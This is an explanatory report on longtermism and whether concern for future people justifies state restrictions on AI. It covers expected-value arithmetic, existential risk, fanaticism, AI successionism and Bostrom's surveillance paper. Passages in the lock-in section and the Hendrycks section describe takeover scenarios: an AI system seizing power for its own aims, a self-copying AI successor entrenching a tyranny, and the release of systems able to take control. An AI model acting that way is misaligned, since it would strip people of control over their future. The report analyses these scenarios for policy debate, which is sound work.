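# Longtermism and the control of AI: whether concern for future people justifies restricting what people may build and say

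## Background: longtermism and the restrictions in dispute

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that far more people may live in the coming centuries and millennia than live now, and that some present choices may decide whether those people exist and how well they live. Many longtermists count the development of artificial intelligence (AI) among these choices because they think advanced AI could kill everyone or give a tyrant permanent power. Longtermism has therefore become part of a political argument about which AI systems companies may build and release, and what researchers may study and publish.

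Critics object that concern for people thousands of years away could excuse almost any control over people alive today. Others think the dangers of AI to living people are reason enough for rules, so they consider the dispute about the far future unnecessary.

### The view and its origins

*Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) defines weak longtermism as the claim that positively affecting the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, and strong longtermism as the claim that it is the key priority. The difference matters for restrictions on AI because a weak longtermist can weigh the future against liberty or the relief of present poverty and decide that liberty matters more, while a strong longtermist has much less room to do so. The word "longtermism" on its own usually means the weak form, as it does in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett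 and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by both supporters and critics.

The central idea of longtermism is older than the term. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greatest difference between the first two. He saw a much greater difference between the last two, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would prevent all the human history still to come.

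Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. A year later he argued that total utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should produce the greatest sum of wellbeing, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013 Nick Beckstead, starting from somewhat broader assumptions, reached the related conclusion that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers.

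Ord and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, had meanwhile helped to found effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In 2009 the two philosophers started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill first used the word "longtermism" within that movement in 2017.

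Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the strong form most exactly in *The case for strong longtermism*. They take the far future to begin surprisingly late, for example a hundred years from now. They claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They call this thesis axiological because it concerns the value of options. They also argue for a separate, deontic thesis about what people ought to do.

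They work through decisions about how a society should spend its money, where an individual should donate and which career to choose, none of which involves forbidding someone else to act. Going from "this is the best use of our money" to "we may stop you" therefore needs a separate argument. Barrett and Schmidt extend longtermism to institutions, including laws. They find its conflicts with freedom, justice and democracy less obvious than they first appear, but offer this as an agenda for research, not a finished defence of any particular control. Longtermists also disagree about how much of life the view should govern. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices.

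### Expected value and the size of the future

Barrett and Schmidt set out the standard case in three premises. The first is that people in the far future matter morally, and matter just as much as people living at any other time. The second is that there may be a great many of them. The third is that we can predictably affect how the far future goes.

Nobody knows how many people will live in the future, so longtermists reason with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate this with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. That figure is a guide to what the ticket is worth, although the holder will never receive £3.

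They then apply the same calculation to humanity. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that we survive for the billion years in which the Earth remains habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. Over those ten million centuries, 10¹⁷ people would live. Multiplying that by the 0.1 per cent chance of survival gives at least 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, expected future people, more than 10,000 times the number alive now.

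With a number that large, very small changes in probability matter a great deal. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion people gives 50 million expected lives saved, at $400 each.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are open to dispute. No one can observe the chance that humanity lasts a billion years, and Greaves and MacAskill worry about a case that rests purely on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with much lower population figures. The sum also counts a life that never begins as a loss. People who hold the total view accept this because they think an added good life makes the world better, but it is rejected by those who hold a person-affecting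 view, on which only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters.

### Existential risk and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. An existential risk is the probability of such an event, though many writers use the phrase for the event as well. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides these catastrophes into four classes:

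- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for something near the greatest feasible control over nature.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets that far, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later destroys them.

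Only one of the four requires everyone to die. Permanent stagnation is also on the list, which makes it harder to cite Bostrom in support of a permanent ban on advanced AI. If advanced AI is necessary for technological maturity, a world that forbids it forever has suffered an existential catastrophe under this classification.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a world tyranny, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Greaves and colleagues explain the underlying idea with a golf ball on a windy green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth across the grass, but once the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. They call a state that lasts in this way a persistent state. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time.

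The idea of persistence answers the objection to longtermism that the effects of our actions fade or become unpredictable long before the year 3000. That may well be true of most actions, but it is less true of an action that changes which lasting state the world settles into.

AI matters here because it might make a tyranny permanent. In one scenario Greaves and MacAskill describe, an authoritarian country is the first to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force then prevents rebellion, and an AI army removes the possibility of a coup. Before dying, the ruler passes control to an AI successor that shares the ruler's goals and can copy itself indefinitely. In a second scenario, the AI system itself takes power to pursue its own aims.

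Fear of lock-in can support restrictions on AI, but it can also count against them. A government able to detect and stop forbidden AI work everywhere would need some of the surveillance and enforcement powers that make a lasting tyranny possible.

### The scale of restrictions

In this report, a restriction is any state-backed rule that limits building, releasing, researching or publishing AI. Restrictions vary widely in severity, and the table lists the main kinds, roughly from lightest to most severe. A training run is the long computation in which a developer fits a model to data, and the model's weights are the numbers that result.

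| Restriction | What the state does | What remains open to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to disclose and test | Requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, share the results and report accidents | Building and releasing any model, once they have met the duties |
| Liability | Makes developers pay for harm that their models cause | Building and releasing any model, at their own financial risk |
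| Licences | Forbids building or release without permission in advance | Whatever the regulator approves |
| Bans on large training runs | Forbids training above a set amount of computation | Smaller models, and models that already exist |
| Limits on research and publication | Forbids certain experiments, or the publication of certain methods, findings or weights | Work on other subjects |

The order is approximate. For example, a licence that officials grant within a week may burden a company less than unlimited liability. The duration of a restriction matters as much as its kind. A moral argument strong enough to justify a six-month ban on large training runs may fall well short of justifying a permanent one.

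Proposals before the US Congress in 2026 cover much of this range. The FRONTIER Act, near the light end, would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful systems after serious incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for ideas as far-reaching as a ban on superintelligence in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

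A company's own decision to withhold a model is not a restriction in this sense, even when the public loses access to the same product. The US government imposed a restriction in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Later that year, Anthropic announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. This was a voluntary choice, which Anthropic can reverse and which does not bind its competitors.

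An executive who holds back a model out of concern for people in the year 3000 acts on a personal conviction, but an official who orders the same thing imposes that conviction, under threat of penalty, on people who may reject it. The official therefore owes them reasons they could be expected to accept. Requests from an agency that has the power to punish a refusal fall between the two, and can amount to coercion even without a formal order.

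Voluntary restraint is also vulnerable to competition. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, according to the Mint article *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. If he is right, a careful company may lose ground to a careless one, which is a common reason for asking the state to impose rules on all of them.

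### The dispute in 2026

In resignation posts that drew more than 125 million views, Coxon warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon also suggested that even a temporary pause in improving AI models might be necessary. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also warned loudly about AI that September. President Trump told the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was pushing for tougher rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors.

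Forlini (2026) observed in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that attacking the philosophy was a way for opponents of regulation to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. If so, the attack did not address much of that anxiety. Coxon's warning was about people who are alive now and a date only a few years off, so even someone who rejects every premise of longtermism still has to ask whether it is correct. The worry also extended beyond philosophers. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

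Longtermists also face critics who want more regulation of AI, or a different kind. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that neglects the realistic dangers of drones, such as collisions with passenger jets, and pays amateurs to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Through this satire, Greenwood argues for the slow, expert and rather boring way the United States actually regulated drones. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review in The New Republic of a book by MacAskill, objects to sacrifices in the present for a speculative future and to the "billionaire politics" behind them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes effective altruism for being close to AI companies and open to handing the future over to AI.

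These critics disagree about what longtermists want. Trump's officials accuse them of holding AI back, while the reviewer in The New Republic accuses them of pressing for growth and AI to the great detriment of people alive today. Each charge fits some longtermists, because whether concern for future people favors faster or slower AI development depends on what one expects AI to do.

### Three positions on restriction

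One position is that concern for future people justifies strong control of AI. If an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of trillions of lives, even a small reduction in its probability may outweigh heavy losses of present freedom and income. This argument draws heavily on Bostrom, who contended that there is a moral case for ranking the reduction of existential risk above every other global public good. He also called the resulting rule for action a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends.

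Opponents reply that such reasoning is dangerous and that governments should reject it. They worry less about the arithmetic than about how officials would use it. *He who fights monsters... and AI*, an essay in New Humanist, warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny" when democracies resort to emergency powers. The essay is about fear of superintelligence in general, but longtermism makes the problem worse in one respect, because an emergency that concerns the next billion years has no natural end.

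Others hold that present risks justify the rules anyway. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 includes a rule of this kind, with a threshold that does not depend on how many people will live in the future. CNA reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

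A person can consistently hold more than one of these positions. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a Talking Points Memo columnist called the popular versions of longtermism and related ideas a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical, but added that this does not show that AI is safe.

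## The argument from future people to restrictions on AI

With every step written out, the longtermist argument for restricting AI runs as follows:

1. People in the future matter as much as people alive today (moral).
2. There may be vastly many of them (empirical).
3. It would be a great loss if they never existed (moral).
4. AI puts their existence or their freedom at risk (empirical).
5. Restrictions on AI lower that risk (empirical).
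6. A benefit this large justifies coercion (moral).

The conclusion is that the state may restrict AI for the sake of future people.

The premise that AI endangers future people is not purely empirical, because it depends partly on whether AI systems could themselves be people in the sense that matters morally. The list also leaves out an assumption about rational choice that the argument needs, which is that a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a guaranteed benefit of ordinary size.

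Equal concern for future people rules out pure time preference, which means valuing wellbeing less simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one 21,000th of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case fails if the rate is even modestly above zero. They report that almost all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero, though in one survey of economists who specialise in the subject only 38 per cent agreed. Someone who gives future people equal weight can still discount them because they may never exist. Barrett and Schmidt cite the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks the annual risk of extinction is high enough that we should mainly consider the next few thousand years.

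People who hold a person-affecting view reject the claim that it would be a great loss if future people never existed.

Someone can also believe that AI is dangerous but doubt that restrictions would help. A witness before Canada's parliament, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, named computer chips as a key point of intervention, because companies could not keep racing at the present pace without huge numbers of them. Limiting chips is a plausible way to slow development, but it lowers the risk only if people use the extra time well and the work does not move to a country with weaker rules.

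### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Greaves and MacAskill take their population figures from scenarios in Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. For each scenario, Newberry multiplies the number of centuries civilisation lasts by the number of lives per century. "Digital people" are conscious minds that run on computers.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total future lives |
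|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital people | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital people | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The lowest figure comes from assuming that humanity lasts about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century.

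These are the numbers of people who would live in each scenario. The expected number also depends on how likely each scenario is, and the largest scenarios account for most of it. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whereas a 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. Their most cautious figure, 10¹⁴, excludes space settlement and digital people.

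Suppose that a restriction on AI lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. On the cautious figure, the benefit is

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, the same reduction is worth about 8,000 lives. That gap is the reason longtermists can reach conclusions about AI that ordinary policy analysis would not. With 10²⁴ expected lives, the benefit rises to 10¹⁸.

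The calculation depends on humanity lasting a very long time once it survives the present danger. Barrett and Schmidt call this the time of perils hypothesis: the risk of extinction is high for the next century or so and then becomes very low. If the risk were instead 10 per cent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is 10¹¹ future lives, and the one-in-a-million reduction would be worth 100,000 of them rather than 100 million. People who think the present risk from AI is very high therefore need a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer.

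Greaves and MacAskill make a similar calculation for AI, but for spending rather than laws. They cite expert estimates of 1 to 10 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence, and adopt 0.1 per cent over the next century as a highly conservative figure. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk. The chance of catastrophe would then fall by one in 100,000, which on the cautious population figure comes to 100 lives saved for every $100 spent. Mosquito nets, their benchmark for doing good in the near future, save about 0.025 lives for the same money.

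AI safety is the only one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples that clearly beats mosquito nets on the cautious figure. Tracking the remaining large asteroids falls far short, and preparing for pandemics falls slightly short. But AI safety also has the weakest data. The asteroid figures draw on decades of sky surveys, while Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides the AI estimates. The result would reverse if, for example, the risk of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and spending $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk. They think estimates low enough to reverse the result would be unreasonable, but they accept that this is contentious.

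The arithmetic also magnifies the harm of mistakes. If a badly designed restriction raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, that would be equivalent to losing 100 million lives by the same calculation. Greaves and MacAskill consider a related worry by imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of promoting science. They answer that it is still rational to act on the best estimates available, even when we know that we have overlooked something. This is a reasonable defence of a donor who gives money to the wrong cause, but it is less reassuring to people coerced under a mistaken government policy.

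### The charge of fanaticism

With the larger populations, even a tiny probability can determine the result. One chance in 10³⁰ of saving 10⁴⁵ people has an expected value of 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. A government that took this calculation literally could impose almost any burden on its citizens for a benefit that will almost certainly never arrive. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up a sure good, however large, for a tiny chance of something vastly better.

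Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if it is chosen, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. They agree that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and they regard this problem, known as fanaticism, as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

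*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, argues that longtermist reasoning in politics draws attention to imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers and away from immediate harms that are harder to count. The paper adds that this reasoning lets people avoid legitimate democratic questions.

One reply is that avoiding fanaticism has strange consequences of its own. Greaves and MacAskill rely on the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who compare a large, certain benefit with a gamble that is very slightly less likely to pay off but pays much more. They then compare that gamble with another altered in the same way, and so on. Each change looks like an improvement. If we accept that each one is, and that the last gamble must therefore be better than the first option, we end up preferring a minute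 chance of a colossal benefit to the certain one. To avoid this conclusion, we must say that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in the odds. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity" and show that it leads to implausibly extreme caution in some cases. Their argument establishes that every option has an unattractive feature, but not that fanaticism is the least unattractive option, and Greaves and MacAskill draw only a tentative conclusion from it.

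Their other main reply is that the probabilities are not especially small. We do not consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has ten times that chance of averting a catastrophe. The reply is weaker for an individual, whose $10,000 donation might change the risk by one in ten billion. Laws are decisions by a whole society, so the reply applies better to restrictions than to private giving.

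Surveys of AI researchers lend the argument some support. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But the case for a restriction depends on how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. For a duty to report accidents, that probability could be thousands of times smaller than the risk of catastrophe itself. For a worldwide ban on large training runs, it could be much larger, but the ban would also have greater drawbacks.

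### How the same premises can favour building AI

Some longtermists argue that the greater mistake would be never to develop advanced AI. They believe humanity will need it to settle other star systems, end scarcity and protect itself against asteroids and engineered diseases. A civilisation that rejected AI out of fear might survive another 100,000 years at roughly today's standard of living and then die out in a natural disaster.

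If a permanent ban on advanced AI confined humanity to Earth, the future would hold about 10¹⁴ lives, compared with about 10³⁶ if biological humans settled the Milky Way. On the total view, assuming the lives were about equally good, the ban would forfeit all but one part in 10²² of the possible value, which is nearly as bad as extinction. The ban would also rule out any digital people the technology might create, which adds to the loss.

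This argument has the same weaknesses as the argument for restrictions. It depends on enormous populations in remote scenarios, and nobody knows whether space settlement requires advanced AI. But someone who accepts such calculations as a reason to restrict AI cannot dismiss them as a reason to build it.

Longtermists can reconcile the two arguments by distinguishing a delay from a permanent ban. Suppose that humanity's future would last a billion years, and that a ten-year pause would postpone all its achievements by ten years. The pause would lose one part in 100 million of the future's value, so on the total view it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe by more than one in 100 million. This case for pausing looks very strong, but it assumes that the pause will end. If the pause had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a permanent ban, and a permanent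 ban would forfeit nearly all of that value, the pause would have to reduce the risk by more than about one in a thousand. Longtermists therefore have reason to care a great deal about how a restriction expires.

Many people who want faster AI development make no such calculation. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes "effective accelerationists" as people who want to speed up AI because they expect it to bring medical advances, higher productivity and better living standards. These benefits would go largely to people alive now and in the next few generations.

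### AI systems as successors

A more radical reversal of the argument starts from the idea that the people of the far future might be AI systems, in which case human extinction would not necessarily end everything valuable. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a Vox definition of AI successionism, according to which its adherents regard AI as our rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans go extinct. Torres distinguishes this from the hope, more common in Silicon Valley, that humans will transform themselves into digital beings, but considers both a threat to our species.

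Some successionists care mainly about intelligence and evolution. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said "we should not resist succession". Others could reach the same conclusion from utilitarianism, which values wellbeing regardless of who has it. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds that benefit greatly from small amounts of resources and so could have stronger claims to those resources than humans do. *Digital minds are most of what matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from population calculations that nearly all expected future minds are digital, even for a reader who is fairly sure that such minds are impossible.

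This complicates the sum about extinction. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation. Greaves and MacAskill use the word "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, and point out that an AI takeover need not reduce the size of the future population. The 100 million lives in the one-in-a-million sum therefore cannot simply carry over to such a case. The stakes would instead be how well the lives in that future go, along with the deaths of the people whom the AI system replaced.

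*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the same forum, questions whether alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is clearly worthwhile for a total utilitarian. If unaligned systems would be just as conscious as aligned ones, the value of the future might be about the same in either case. A commenter replies that most of the value in the future will come from agents who deliberately try to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. If so, it matters enormously who controls the future and what they want. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether humans would pursue the good more reliably than AI systems would.

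Longtermists also object that critics misunderstand why they discuss digital beings. Barrett and Schmidt call it a common misconception that longtermists aim to create digital beings. They say longtermists more often mention such beings to show how large the future population might be, and so how much depends on making the future go well.

### Hendrycks's criticism of utilitarians at AI companies

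Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the danger is real and close. In September 2026, he argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies threaten humanity more than accelerationists do, because they are more numerous among the industry's leaders and because their concern for wellbeing sounds kind. He cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

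Hendrycks worries about how influential figures with ties to effective altruism would choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of vastly more wellbeing. This worry would apply even if none of them endorse human extinction, which he allows may be the case. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian might see this as a harmful lock-in that deprives countless AI minds of good lives, and might be tempted to release systems capable of taking control. Hendrycks notes that the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly.

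The evidence shows that some people in and around the industry take seriously the idea of handing over control, and that people with roots in effective altruism hold senior positions. It does not show that any of them would defy a democratic decision. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates, and someone comfortable with extinction in theory may do nothing to bring it about.

Effective altruists have had mixed reactions. The member who started the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* praised the article as well informed and urged others to be ready to answer it. Commenters there objected that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. One wrote that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. Another argued that even a successionist has to solve the alignment problem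 first, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and not anyone's happiness. If so, a successionist also has a reason to support a pause, at least until someone knows how to build a worthwhile successor.

The commenter also objected that Hendrycks treats impartial concern for everyone as mistaken because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion. The commenter noted that slave owners would have found the conclusions of impartiality unwelcome too.

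Hendrycks offers an alternative in *Eigenism* (2026), proposing that an agent should multiply each being's wellbeing, *w*, by that being's connectedness to the agent, *c*, and add up the results: Σ *c* × *w*. A parent may then care more for a child than for a stranger. The proposal rejects the premise that future people matter as much as present ones, because people in the distant future will mostly have weak connections to us. Large numbers of them therefore count for much less than they would if everyone mattered equally.

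Hendrycks may be right that impartial utilitarianism can endanger humanity, but critics think his proposed replacement creates other problems. A commenter in the forum thread complained that people may be more closely connected to those of their own sex or race, and that a table in the paper gives the family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* criticises how the theory divides concern among copies of the same mind. Under the theory, if enough copies of a person are already suffering, creating 100 quadrillion more would be barely bad or not bad at all.

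### Who accepts the whole argument

No leading academic statement of longtermism uses all six premises to justify a general licence for coercion. Bostrom's rule of thumb comes closest. Some effective altruists use the argument informally to defend delaying AI, but they tend to treat the delay as something "we" would choose, without discussing whom the state would have to force.

Greaves and MacAskill accept the early premises but stop short of the last. They recommend technical research on AI safety and policy work that encourages countries and companies to cooperate. Their claim about what we ought to do applies only where acting on it would violate no serious side-constraint. A side-constraint is a moral prohibition, such as the one against torture, that good consequences do not easily override. Barrett and Schmidt also stop short of endorsing coercion.

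Some of the strongest demands for coercion come from people who argue mainly from the danger to everyone now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review, accuses them of wanting superintelligence eventually, once people know how to control it. If the accusation is accurate, they favour a long pause rather than a permanent ban, and longtermist calculations tend to support the same policy.

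Hendrycks rejects the premise of equal concern for future people, but suggests that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, it may make sense for the US government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. That would restrict people because of their moral beliefs, and it could go well beyond the rules on testing and release that most longtermists have in mind.

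## Whether the argument permits unlimited control

The last premise of the longtermist argument is that a benefit as large as humanity's future justifies coercion. The arithmetic sets no upper limit on that coercion. If a testing rule that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives, a secret police force that lowers it by the same amount is worth the same, minus whatever harm the police do. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think the argument goes too far, because governments that followed it would demand more than their citizens could accept.

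Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known description of what extreme control might involve. Critics cite the paper as proof that longtermism leads to a police state, while defenders reply that Bostrom only analyses the idea, and both can find passages to support their reading.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

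Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have helped only briefly, until physicists shut out of their field guessed the reason. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Even his optimistic version ends with police raids on private homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials.

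The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
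- Countries have no dependable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially where their security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or something equally bad, such as a halving of world output for more than a decade. He sets the bar below extinction because he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent large-scale destruction. His argument for surveillance therefore does not depend on counting future people, so rejecting longtermism does not refute it.

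He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Strangelets, in the last row, are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a different form.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | Safe first strike | States or other powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something devastating |
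| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage because they benefit from it |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that everyone thought was safe destroys the planet |

Unnoticed errors are a real danger. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

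AI could produce at least two of these vulnerabilities, and they call for very different controls. Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as an example of powerful actors facing bad incentives, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A freely available model that taught anyone to make a lethal virus would be closer to easy nukes.

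### The four remedies

Restricting technology is the remedy closest to current proposals for AI. Bostrom rejects ending all technological development because that would mean permanent stagnation, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. He favours narrower limits, such as discouraging research on using lasers to enrich uranium. His broader principle, "differential technological development", is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

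A second possibility is to change what people want. This would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes, because a handful of malicious people might be enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Changing the attitudes of a few powerful states could help more, though he expects it to be difficult.

That leaves policing and global governance. To show how far policing might go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. He says he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent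 of world output in total.

He uses "global governance" to mean the ability to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to cheat. He thinks civilisation would need both this and extremely effective policing to protect itself against black balls in general, but a particular danger may require only one. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help in a confrontation between states, and thinks it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with firm control over their own populations.

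If the main danger from AI is a race among a few developers, Bostrom's reasoning supports an enforceable agreement among those developers and their governments. It gives little support to making everyone in the world wear a camera. The argument for mass surveillance becomes much stronger if ordinary users could cause a catastrophe with widely available equipment.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that it gives us a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether strengthening them would be right overall, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.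 The policing he has in mind would suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, although who identifies those acts is a question of democratic legitimacy.

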